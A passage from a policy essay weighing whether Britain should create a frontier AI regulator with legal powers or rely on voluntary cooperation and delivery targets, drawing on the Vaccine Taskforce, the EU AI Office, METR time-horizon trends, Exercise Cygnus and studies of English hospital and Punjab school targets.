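New Zealand could appraise its public service chief executives as a group because one commissioner employed them all. Frontier AI policy also needs the cooperation of private companies, most of them foreign, which governments can't influence with public service bonuses. Some MPs and analysts therefore think coordination is unsuitable for the hardest cases. They want a body with a legal duty to deal with the risk, its own budget and powers to make others comply.

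The argument for a single body is clearest when a developer refuses a request. Suppose the AI Security Institute tests a new model, concludes that it would let an amateur shut down a hospital's computers, and asks the developer to delay the release. The developer disagrees, based on its own tests. A delivery unit could bring the dispute to the Prime Minister within days, and a shared target could give several ministers a reason to care about it, but neither could make the company wait, whereas a body with legal powers could. Its duty would also make the subject harder to drop when ministers lost interest, and its own budget would let it hire testers without first persuading another ministry to pay.

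### The Vaccine Taskforce

Britain's best example is the Vaccine Taskforce, although it had the money but not the legal powers. The government set it up inside the business ministry in April 2020 because it feared the civil service did not know enough to secure COVID-19 vaccines quickly. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), the Taskforce had to support research, choose which vaccines to buy, secure enough doses and build up manufacturing in Britain. The health ministry and the National Health Service (NHS) remained responsible for vaccinating people.

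The Taskforce's chair started in May, set the strategy and reported directly to the Prime Minister rather than to either ministry. By December the Taskforce had the equivalent of about 200 full-time staff, about 80 of them from outside the civil service. The business ministry expected to spend £6.2 billion on vaccines and manufacturing by 2022–23, up from the £5.2 billion the Treasury had approved in September.

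Each investment still needed a full business case, but decisions came faster. The Treasury raised the ministry's limit for a single investment from £70 million to £150 million. For anything larger, the ministry cut the decision time from four weeks to between seven and nine days. A new panel of four ministers, from the business and health ministries, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, then reviewed these larger purchases. By 8 December it had met six times and approved every vaccine contract.

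Officials began with about 190 vaccines in development around the world. They ruled out those that could not start clinical trials in 2020, which left about 50, then narrowed the list to 23 and began detailed checks on 12. Nobody knew which would work, and in June the ministry put the chance of having a successful vaccine in use on time at between 26 and 77 per cent, so it bought several types.

| Developer | Doses | Contract signed |
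|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford | 100 million | August 2020 |
| Valneva | 60 million | September 2020 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech | 40 million | October 2020 |
| Novavax | 60 million | October 2020 |
| Moderna | 7 million | November 2020 |

The medicines regulator approved the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December 2020, and the NHS gave the first doses six days later. A new vaccine normally takes at least ten years. Civil Service World's *NAO lauds vaccine rollout but flags staff-fatigue concerns* reported that by October 2021 the UK Vaccine Taskforce had agreements with six suppliers for more than 340 million doses. Scientists and drug companies deserve most of the credit for the speed, and an ordinary ministry might have bought the same vaccines a little later. But the UK Vaccine Taskforce (2020) argued that signing early, before anyone knew which vaccines worked, secured early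 doses and gave the NHS time to prepare. The National Audit Office later agreed that early supply was crucial.

The National Audit Office had reservations about the deals the government made to secure vaccines quickly. The five contracts came to £2.9 billion, or about £580 million each, roughly twice what officials had estimated in June. The ministry agreed to pay £914 million before the regulator had approved any vaccine, and only one contract promised a full refund if the vaccine failed. Four of the five set no limit on what taxpayers might owe if a vaccine harmed people and they sued the manufacturer. Officials had not scored the candidates on a common scale, which made it harder to compare the choices afterwards. The National Audit Office did not judge whether the deals were good value.

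Responsibility for the Taskforce was also more divided than the idea of a single owner suggests. The chair set the strategy, while the business ministry answered to Parliament for the money. A senior official was responsible for the Taskforce's performance, but the government did not settle the details of that role until November, by which time the ministry had already signed at least four of the five contracts.

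### Buying a vaccine and living with a risk

The Vaccine Taskforce had a job it could finish, because officials could count doses and delivery dates. The government closed it in September 2022, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*. Work on frontier AI risk has no equivalent end point, because developers keep releasing new models and last year's tests may not apply to them. Even for vaccines, the Taskforce recommended a permanent system to develop, make and supply them. It gave the government this recommendation in December 2020, in a document that stayed unpublished for three years, according to Wise (2024) in *Covid-19 taskforce called for a new national vaccine agency*.

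The drug companies also wanted to sell. The Taskforce could win them over with advance payments and protection from lawsuits, so it did not need to force them. A developer that wants to release a model is in conflict with a government that wants to delay it, and money may not resolve that conflict. The Taskforce is therefore good evidence for giving a body a large budget and a direct line to the Prime Minister, but it provides little evidence on whether the body needs legal powers.

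In the vaccine programme, the medicines regulator had a legal veto, and the officials who bought the vaccines did not decide whether they were safe. The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce copies the buyers' side of this arrangement, and its chair, Lord Vallance, had a leading role in the vaccine work, as Computer Weekly's *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* noted. AI has no equivalent of the medicines regulator, since the AI Security Institute can test a model but cannot refuse it approval.

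### Labour's promise of binding rules

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised to fill this gap with "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, wants the government to keep that promise.

By May 2026 MPs were asking where the bill was. In an exchange that Westminster Brief reproduces, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, replied that Britain regulated AI "at the point of use", meaning through whichever regulator covers the activity, and relied on the AI Security Institute for work on the models themselves. When a Liberal Democrat asked directly about the bill, he pointed to the government's AI opportunities plan, which he said was 75 per cent complete and which, unlike the manifesto promise, had a public dashboard.

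In September a government spokesperson conceded that existing rules might not always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). But at Labour's conference that month, Narayan said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026), John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without a licence, but the training is unlikely to be a crime. Buyers found nothing in British law aimed specifically at frontier models. Copyright law also does not stop a company from training a dangerous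 model abroad and selling it in Britain.

On 30 November Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help, but announced no bill for frontier AI. Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against one. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed its own law, and that no single country could pass such a law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). About two and a half years after the manifesto, its promise still had no bill and no date.

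MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still want a law. In November they called for a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. Their main reason is that ministers who answer to Parliament should decide which risks the public accepts, but voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's.

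As an example of the alternative, Ritchie cites Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model in 2026. Anthropic judged the model too good at hacking to release widely, and its executives chose which organisations could use it to repair their own software. The AI Security Institute examined the model, but the British government had no formal say in the plan. Ritchie also argues that one regulator for models could mean less regulation overall, because the government could ask a few developers once to make their models harder to trick, instead of asking thousands of businesses that use the models but can't change how the models work.

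### The case for voluntary agreements

Defenders of the present arrangement argue that Britain is in a weak position because the American and Chinese companies behind most leading models can decide not to offer them there. If they left, British firms would lose the best tools and the AI Security Institute might lose its view of the risks, even though the models would still exist. Reynolds said that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. He thought it would be counter-productive to require companies by law to have independent experts test models before release.

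Britain has gained a good deal from cooperation. The Institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to the Mythos models, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). Developers have less to fear from showing a weakness to testers who cannot punish them, and British officials worry that a new regulator could end this early access, Constantin reports. Ministers point to existing regulators to deal with harm to people in Britain. Ofcom, for example, enforces rules on communications, and the Information Commissioner's Office those on personal data (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026).

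The United States has also chosen voluntary rules. In October 2026 the White House and leading AI companies published a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, meant to lead to a standard for industry self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it a positive step in many ways but said it left questions open. A strict British law would now differ from the approach of the country where most of the companies are based.

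The fear of losing access is reasonable, but nobody has tested it in Britain. Byrne, who chairs the business committee, answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in the country, whoever builds it. Whether that works depends on how much the companies value British customers. Voluntary cooperation has not guaranteed access either. Ritchie notes that the American government cut off everyone outside the United States from Anthropic's Fable model after its release, and Britain had no say.

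To address the worry about the Institute, Ritchie would keep the regulator separate from it and strictly limit what the two could share, and points out that companies already trust the Institute not to pass their secrets to existing regulators. This might not fully reassure a developer, since a regulator with the power to demand evidence could ask the company for the same information. Ritchie also worries that companies may become less willing to share models as the models become more dangerous, partly because a warning from the Institute could help someone sue them for negligence. A voluntary system could then fail when the government most needed it.

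### The EU AI Office

The European Union has already given a public body the powers that British ministers are reluctant to create. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its European AI Office. Developers have had to follow those rules since August 2025. They must tell the Commission once they know that a model they are building will count among the most advanced, and they must assess and reduce its risks. The Act defines this category partly by the computing power used in training.

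The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model for testing, and it can order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €200 million, because 3 per cent of that is only €6 million.

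When the Commission announced the Office's structure in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and technology specialists. Some of them were to promote AI in Europe, so fewer were available to supervise frontier models.

The Office spent its first year on persuasion. It collected information from developers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and companies discuss how to assess and reduce risks. Most of the relevant developers signed the EU's code of practice, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Before its new powers took effect in August, the Commission said it would continue the dialogues, perhaps intensify them, and use the powers where dialogue was not enough.

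This resembles how the AI Security Institute works, except that a European official can order a company to comply if it refuses a request. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the Office's first months of enforcement will shape whether companies take the code seriously or treat it as a gesture. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which, because a successful dialogue produces no fine or order.

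The EU's experience does not yet settle whether Britain should give a body legal powers. Supporters of voluntary agreements can point out that Anthropic gave early access to Mythos to the British Institute, which has no legal powers, and not to the European Office, whose rules already applied. But the Office could not yet compel anyone when Anthropic did this. The EU also has about six times as many people as Britain, so a company that accepts European rules to keep its European customers might not do the same for a British law.

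### When other ministries step back

Once one body has the duty and the money to deal with frontier AI risk, ministers with other worries can stop working on it and say it is somebody else's problem. The Covid-19 Inquiry criticised Britain's reliance on putting one ministry, known as the lead department, in charge of emergencies that affect the whole of government.

The Vaccine Taskforce had the opposite problem, because the owner left others out. Its purchases determined much of the NHS's work. The Pfizer vaccine needed storage at between −80°C and −60°C and came in packs of 975 doses that lasted five days after thawing. Yet Public Health England, the agency that stored and distributed vaccines, complained that people who knew how to run a vaccination programme were not always on the Taskforce's senior boards. The agency and the NHS did not get regular senior seats on its main board until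 September 2020. By August they and the health ministry had each set up their own board to plan the vaccinations. The health secretary then put one NHS official in charge of the roll-out, and a new joint board brought the organisations together.

A British AI regulator would also need other ministries. It could order a developer to withdraw a model that was good at breaking into hospitals' computers, but it could not repair those computers. The business committee notes that finding a weakness protects a service only if somebody can identify the affected systems and fix them. It also warns that developers, especially in China, are releasing more open-weight models, which anyone can download and are hard to control afterwards. A regulator could fine the company that released such a model but could not recall the copies, so hospitals would still depend on the health ministry to keep their defences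 up to date.

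## The case against central targets for an uncertain risk

Delivery units, shared targets and a regulator with legal powers all need someone at the centre of government to define success in advance. Sceptics think ministers can do this for hospital waiting times but not for frontier AI.

Targets suit services that do much the same thing many times a day. Under Blair's four-hour target for emergency departments, a manager could change a rota one week and see the effect the next. Four hours meant the same in 2004 as in 2001, and hospitals could copy others that were already doing the job well. With frontier AI, the worst outcomes have not happened, the models change every few months, and researchers disagree about how to measure what the models can do.

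Rare outcomes also make it hard to tell whether a policy has worked. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent a year and a new policy halves it. The policy would raise a country's chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years from about 35 per cent to about 60 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence for the policy, and the ministers who chose it would probably have left office by then.

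Targets for things ministers control, such as the number of models tested, would avoid this problem, but sceptics worry that everyone would mistake the number for a measure of safety.

### Reforms that only look right

The best-known version of this worry comes from research on aid to poor countries. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2012), in *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)*, borrow the term isomorphic mimicry from sociology to describe governments that copy the outward form of successful ones without working any better. For example, donors ask a country to pass a law requiring competitive bids for government contracts because they can easily check that the law exists. In Africa, reforms changed how governments wrote their budgets but not how they spent the money. A country is in a capability trap when it can keep adopting such reforms, and receiving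 money for them, without improving.

One of the three researchers reviewed the sixth in a series of large education projects in one African country. The previous five, over twenty years, had all aimed to build schools and strengthen the education ministry. They had built the schools, but the ministry could still barely run the sixth project.

Their alternative is problem-driven iterative adaptation. Officials start from a problem that local people have identified, instead of a solution that worked elsewhere. Their leaders let them depart from the plan and experiment. They learn the results while they can still change course, and they involve the people who will have to make the new arrangement work.

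Suppose a British hospital discovers that an AI agent is attacking its booking system and takes two days to find an official who will deal with it. A team using this approach would start by trying to shorten that delay, rather than by setting up a new body or promising a set number of trained staff. Hospital staff, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute might try a shared telephone line for a month, then a duty officer, and keep whichever worked better.

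The theory fits Britain imperfectly because Britain has no aid donors to please. But voters and foreign governments can see a new institution more easily than they can tell whether it works. On this view, the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce and the AI Cabinet Committee remain unproven until somebody can name a problem they have solved.

This approach overlaps with Barber's, whose priority reviews also sent people to see what was happening and spread what worked. The main difference is that Barber let officials change their methods but not the target, whereas Andrews and colleagues would let them revise the goal too. They also cite a study of 6,000 World Bank projects in which the extent of supervision and early-warning indicators were correlated with results. That favours having somebody track the work, although a correlation cannot show that the tracking caused the results.

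### Managing by learning

Toby Lowe, a British researcher on public management, objects to outcome targets even in ordinary services. A person's health depends on income, housing, family and luck as well as on doctors. *Managing the Complexity of Outcomes* therefore treats such outcomes as products of a whole system rather than of any one organisation's programme. A manager held responsible for one may improve the figure instead of the outcome because it is easier, as critics say some hospitals did with waiting times.

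Lowe, French and colleagues (2020), in *New development*, propose an approach called Human Learning Systems. Lowe's *how do you know if you are effective?* replaces figures with questions for public-sector leaders to ask themselves, such as whether their processes make learning the main way to improve and whether people in different organisations can coordinate well. *Human Learning Systems*, a practical guide by Lowe, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2024), organises the work into learning cycles, or repeated rounds of trying something and adjusting it. Leaders act as stewards of the conditions for this work. Lowe, Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge the paradox of planning for results that nobody can plan.

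This suits frontier AI in one respect, because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work on the next generation of models. But learning, like targets, needs feedback. A team helping families can see within weeks whether a family is coping, while officials trying to prevent a catastrophe may get no such feedback for years, whichever method they use. They would have to learn from near misses, tests and exercises.

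Without targets, it is also harder to hold anyone to account, because the public can see when a minister misses a target but can't easily disprove a minister's claim that the ministries are learning. Ministers judged New Zealand's sectors by signs of cooperation, so the sectors could have given good answers to Lowe's question about coordination while achieving little for the public.

### How far the models move between reviews

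The sceptics' most specific objection is about speed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times paid professionals on a set of tasks, then runs the model on each task several times. It fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

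In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that rate, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.8 in the three months between quarterly reviews (2^(3/3.6)) and about 10 in a year (2^(12/3.6)).

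| Months after November 2026 | Growth since November | Time horizon if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 27 hours |
| 3 | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 6 | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 9 | 5.7 times | 153 hours |
| 12 | 10 times | 272 hours |

The last figure is nearly seven working weeks. Suppose that in November 2026 ministers had given the AI Security Institute a year to build tests hard enough for a model with a 100-hour time horizon. The target would have looked ambitious, because 100 hours was almost four times the current figure. But on METR's trend, models would pass 100 hours in just under seven months. A delivery unit could rate the work green at every review, and the Institute could finish on time with tests that were already too easy.

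In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR reported that its test set had relatively few tasks left that the latest models could not do. By May, it was warning that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

Ministers could set a target that rises as models improve, such as tests at least twice as long as the best public model's time horizon. This would deal with much of the problem of models outpacing a fixed target, but only if people trust the time horizon measurement, and there are several reasons to be cautious about it.

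The January update changed the mix of tasks, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This raised the implied yearly growth from under five-fold to about seven-fold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times moved the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. Applying that margin to the November figure gives yearly growth of between 8 and 13 times. But the time horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

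Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal multiples are not always equal steps in difficulty. A ten-fold longer time horizon also doesn't mean ten times the danger. Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

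*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google report for their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam takes this as evidence that forecasts of very rapid progress are wrong. It also means that a minister choosing a target could get very different numbers from two reasonable measures of the same thing.

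### Preparedness scores before Covid-19

If a risk is hard to measure, a government might instead measure how prepared it is. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, shortly before Covid-19, scored countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second. By June 2020 both were among the worst-hit countries, according to *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*, while Jamaica and Fiji, which had ranked among the least prepared, had virtually eliminated the virus.

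Researchers then compared the scores with death rates across countries using the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and would have been negative if better-prepared countries had suffered fewer deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* gives an r of 0.31 between the Index and deaths per million up to July 2020, and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation. Both relationships are weak, and countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths. The two sets of scores agreed closely with each other (r = 0.82), so a government that checked one against the other would have been falsely reassured. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* found that the Index also failed to predict responses among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

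Later work was more favorable to the Index. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, studied the larger EU countries and the UK. Higher scores were associated with more deaths early on (r = 0.52), were unrelated to deaths by the end of 2020, and were associated with fewer deaths by July 2021 (r = −0.55).

Differences in how countries count deaths explain part of the puzzle. Countries with high preparedness scores tend to record more of their Covid-19 deaths, and many have older populations, who were more likely to die. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* adjusts for both. After 300 days, a 10 per cent higher score went with about 10 per cent fewer deaths, though the true reduction could have been anywhere from nothing to about 20 per cent.

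The Index therefore probably measured something useful. But the expected relationship appeared only in figures running to July 2021, or after researchers made two corrections, and an average across many countries was a poor guide to whether Britain was ready. There would be no deaths against which to check a score for frontier AI readiness, so ministers could not discover a mistake in it until a disaster happened.

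### What became of Exercise Cygnus

Britain had better evidence of its weaknesses than the Index provided. In October 2016 more than 950 people from ministries, the NHS, local services and prisons spent three days rehearsing a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, with up to half the population infected and between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths. The report on the exercise said Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Its 22 detailed lessons covered problems such as the lack of spare capacity in hospitals and social care.

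In *Module 1*, Baroness Hallett (2024), the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found that a committee of ministers discussed pandemic flu in February 2017 without mentioning the exercise's main conclusion. The ministers asked officials to set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, and their committee never met again. The board planned to finish its work by early 2018, then postponed the date by a year. Officials moved to planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

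By June 2020, three months after the first lockdown began, the government had completed 8 of the 22 lessons across the UK in more than three and a half years. Scotland had completed 14 when the pandemic struck.

Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry he had been reassured that "essentially everything was in hand because there was a structure". He mistook a board with a work plan for preparation, which is close to what Andrews and colleagues warn about. Hallett made a similar criticism, that exercises and reports had become "an end in themselves".

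Supporters of delivery units can also cite Cygnus, which is at least as much evidence of missing follow-up as of bad targets. The board had a deadline and a list of tasks, but nobody senior reviewed its progress regularly and nobody faced consequences when it stopped meeting. A Prime Minister holding stocktakes on the 22 lessons would have noticed a year without a meeting. But stocktakes depend on a leader's attention, which went elsewhere in 2019, and many leaders would probably have made the same choice.

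### Measuring the response instead of the risk

Supporters of targets can reasonably reply that a government doesn't need to count prevented catastrophes. It can hold unannounced exercises, time how long officials take to decide, and publish the share of past lessons it has acted on, all of which ministries control.

Real events are rare, but ministers can order as many exercises as they like. They need a fair number, because a government that would cope only half the time still has a one in 16 chance of passing four quarterly exercises in a row. Its chance of passing twelve monthly ones is about one in 4,000. Assembling 950 people every month is unrealistic, but a dozen duty officials could spend an afternoon working out who takes charge when an AI agent gets into the benefits system. Hallett recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. That would be far too infrequent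 for AI, because on METR's trend time horizons would double ten times in three years, growing roughly a thousand-fold. The trend is unlikely to hold so exactly for so long, but even a much slower one would make the last exercise out of date.

Officials can shorten their time to decision by making worse decisions. Disconnecting a hospital's computers in ten minutes may do more harm than waiting an hour to learn which ones an attacker has reached. People from outside government could score the quality of the decision as well as the time it took. Hallett wants outsiders, known as a red team, to challenge the planning of exercises. Scoring quality would make the measure less objective, but Barber's ratings also relied on judgement.

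Choosing what to rehearse is harder. Cygnus started in week seven of its imagined pandemic, so nobody practised stopping the virus from spreading, and no British exercise before Covid-19 tested mass contact tracing or lockdowns. Ministries that respond quickly to a rehearsed attack on a hospital might not know what to do if a developer lost control of a model. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) reports that the Government Office for Science set out the scenarios in July 2026. They could be a starting point, although officials can prepare for scenarios they have already read. Exercises based on what the newest models did in the Institute's latest tests would be more realistic. They would also get harder, so a slower response next year might not mean that the ministries had got worse. Repeating one scenario unchanged, alongside the new ones, would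 give a fairer comparison.

Publishing the share of lessons closed would have served Britain well before Covid-19, because ministers would have learned more in 2019 from a figure like 36 per cent than from second place in an international ranking. But this measure gives a central store of guidance the same weight as extra hospital capacity, and officials who write the lessons can choose easy ones. Hallett also found that jargon had disguised unfinished tasks.

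The government now tracks its response to the Inquiry on a public dashboard, according to its reply to a later report. By its June 2025 update, it had already closed a recommendation to publish reports on preparedness for civil emergencies (UK Government, 2025). The public can learn from that entry what the government has done about reporting, but not whether the country is better prepared. A stricter rule would let only the exercise team close a lesson, and only after a later exercise in which the same fault did not recur. Even then, completing all 22 Cygnus lessons would not have given Britain a system for mass testing, because the exercise did not cover mass testing.

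With these safeguards, the three measures meet the sceptics' objection on whether ministries can act together in an emergency, and it would be reasonable to set targets for them. The objection still applies to the risk itself, because a perfect exercise record doesn't show whether a developer's safeguards work. Ministers depend on the AI Security Institute's evaluations for that, and a fixed numerical target would discourage the Institute from changing its methods as the models change. It would be more useful to require the Institute to publish regularly what it has found, what it could not test and why.

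## Whether delivery units and targets improve results or only figures

Most of the evidence on targets comes from hospitals and schools, because thousands of them do similar work and keep records of it. Supporters of delivery units point to waiting times and exam results that improved after a government began to track them. Sceptics reply that officials may have improved the figures without improving the services behind them, which researchers call gaming. Results can also improve for reasons unrelated to the target, such as a bigger budget or a recovery from an unusually bad year. The better studies therefore compare places that faced a target with similar places that did not.

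### English hospitals and their neighbours

In 1997, National Health Service patients waited about 23 weeks on average for non-urgent hospital treatment, and some waited more than 18 months. In 2000 the government promised to cut the maximum wait in England in stages, to six months by 2005. It also gave each hospital a public rating of zero to three stars, based partly on waiting times. Under this regime, which critics called "targets and terror", hospitals that did well gained more control over their own affairs, and managers of hospitals that did badly could lose their jobs.

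Scotland is a useful comparison because its hospitals belonged to the same health service and, until 1999, followed much the same policies. The Scottish government then took charge of them and kept a maximum wait of 12 months, but did not publish each hospital's waiting times or dismiss managers over them. Anything that affected both countries, such as a new surgical technique, should have changed waits in both. If English waits fell faster than Scottish waits only after England introduced its targets, the targets are a likely cause.

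Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The figures below are invented to show how it works.

| Share of people on the list waiting over six months | Before 2000 | After 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 30% | 22% | −8 points |
| Scotland | 20% | 18% | −2 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −6 points |

English waits improved by eight points and Scottish waits improved by two without the targets, so the estimated effect of the targets is six points. This estimate is right only if English waits would also have improved by two points without the targets.

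*Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compares waits in England and Scotland using quarterly figures from 1997 to 2004. The share of people waiting over six months fell by six to nine percentage points more in England than in Scotland, depending on the data source. The lower estimate is a cut of about a fifth. Waits of over a year fell by about 60 per cent relative to Scotland. Before 2000 the yearly changes in the two countries did not differ significantly, which supports using Scotland as a control. The effect shrank but did not disappear after allowing for health spending, staff numbers or death rates.

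Some of the gap opened because Scottish waits grew longer in 2001 and 2002, according to two of the three data sources. If the cause was specific to Scotland, the comparison would overstate the effect of the English targets. The researchers also could not separate the effect of the targets from the effects of the threat of dismissal, the closer attention to each hospital, or Blair's delivery unit, which started work a year after the government announced the targets.

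The choice of data mattered because both governments' published figures made waiting times look better than they were. Scotland, for example, left out patients who had turned down a date or whose condition doctors considered a low priority. In December 2002 about 109,000 people were waiting in Scotland, but the official figure was about 79,000. The published figures showed almost nobody in Scotland waiting more than a year, but under English counting rules Scotland would have missed its target. English officials usually counted a patient's wait from zero again if the patient postponed treatment.

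Propper and colleagues therefore also used records of admitted patients. Neither government used these to check whether hospitals met their targets, so nobody had much reason to manipulate them. The fall in English waits is less clear in these records than in the published figures, but England's advantage over Scotland is still about six points. This is probably the best evidence that the improvement was real.

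In figures that Bevan and Hood collected for 1999 to 2005, the share of patients waiting over six months fell sharply in England but did not fall in Wales or Northern Ireland. Propper and colleagues note that Bevan and Hood did not test statistically whether the English policy caused the difference. The King's Fund, a British health think tank, also reports that waits fell faster in England than elsewhere in the United Kingdom between 1996 and 2006.

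Managers might have cut waits by rushing patients or neglecting other work. The health economics research organisation OHE (2016) reports that a follow-up paper found no decline in the quality of care, as measured by deaths and readmissions.

Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for such side effects from Blair's four-hour target for emergency departments. They used data from all 155 hospital trusts in England, the bodies that run its public hospitals. Waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the distortions critics had predicted. But every trust faced the target, so the study had no comparison group, and some kinds of gaming would not show up in the data.

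Other hospitals have gamed similar targets. In New Zealand, staff in at least four health districts found ways round a six-hour target for emergency departments. Some discharged patients to short-stay units that existed only in name, and others stopped the clock early.

### Ministries changed more than classrooms

DeliverEd, the largest research programme on delivery units, studied education in Ghana, Jordan, Pakistan, Sierra Leone and Tanzania. The Education Commission, an international organisation, led it with the University of Oxford, and Britain's foreign ministry funded it. The British government had also helped to fund delivery units in Ghana and Pakistan, so it had some interest in good results, but most of the findings were disappointing, which makes them easier to trust.

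In the programme's synthesis, *The Role of Delivery Approaches in Education Systems Reform*, Bell, Leaver and colleagues (2023) counted 142 delivery units in 80 countries. Ghana's unit began by setting targets for the heads of education agencies, who reported to the minister every quarter. The agency heads became clearer about the national goals and worked together more. They achieved all 12 of the first year's targets, but most of these were policy documents, such as a framework for training teachers.

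Jordan had three delivery units working on education at once. The unit in the royal court obtained money and land for a teacher-training college, which opened on schedule, and helped get a law passed for a new curriculum centre. But national teaching standards came two years late because foreign donors and other advisers disagreed about them, and no unit could overrule the donors. A plan to license teachers failed after the teachers' union campaigned against it.

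Sierra Leone's unit improved the ministry's data and helped the minister secure funding and cabinet approval quickly. It had no formal targets or penalties at the time of the research, so its experience suggests what a minister's backing can do without them. But the evidence is thin, resting mainly on 15 interviews with officials and outside partners. Much of the research across the programme relied on people's memories of events several years earlier.

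None of this work shows that children learned more. The Education Commission's *Deliberate Disrupters* (2023) concluded that the schemes "mostly fell short in improving learning outcomes", and that many did not measure them. Bell and colleagues found that the units did best on tasks that a few officials at the centre could complete. Teachers and district staff often lacked the money or authority to do what the unit wanted.

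### Punjab's red flags

The Pakistani province of Punjab offers the most rigorous test, because its scheme was large and its chief minister, Shahbaz Sharif, was committed to it, chairing all 39 review meetings from 2012 to 2018. *Pulling the lever* (Brock, 2014) reports that by 2014 Barber was claiming 1.5 million more children in school and a 10 per cent rise in attendance by pupils and teachers. Das, a World Bank staff member, thought the evidence fitted a continuing improvement in school inputs and perhaps small changes in enrolment, but showed little about learning.

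Inspectors visited each of the province's 52,000 state schools on a random day every month. Officials grouped the schools into clusters of about 20, each with a supervisor. If a cluster's average on a measure such as teacher attendance fell below a set level, the monthly report marked it red, and senior officials reprimanded the supervisor at the next meeting.

Gulzar, Ladino and colleagues (2025), in *Command and Can't Control*, used these cut-offs as a natural experiment. If the cut-off for teacher attendance were 85 per cent, a cluster at 84.9 per cent would be marked red and one at 85.1 per cent would not, although the difference between them might be luck. They compared the following year's results in clusters that had received more red flags in this near-random way with results in clusters that had received fewer.

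The flags made almost no difference. A large increase in flagging, more than double the average, raised teacher attendance by about a tenth of a percentage point. English scores rose by 0.6 points, and the researchers found no significant effect on pupil attendance, school buildings, or mathematics or Urdu scores. Flagged schools did not receive more visits from supervisors or change head teachers more often. Schools with more attendance flags had slightly larger budgets, by about $48 to $60 a year, but the researchers found no clear sign that they spent more.

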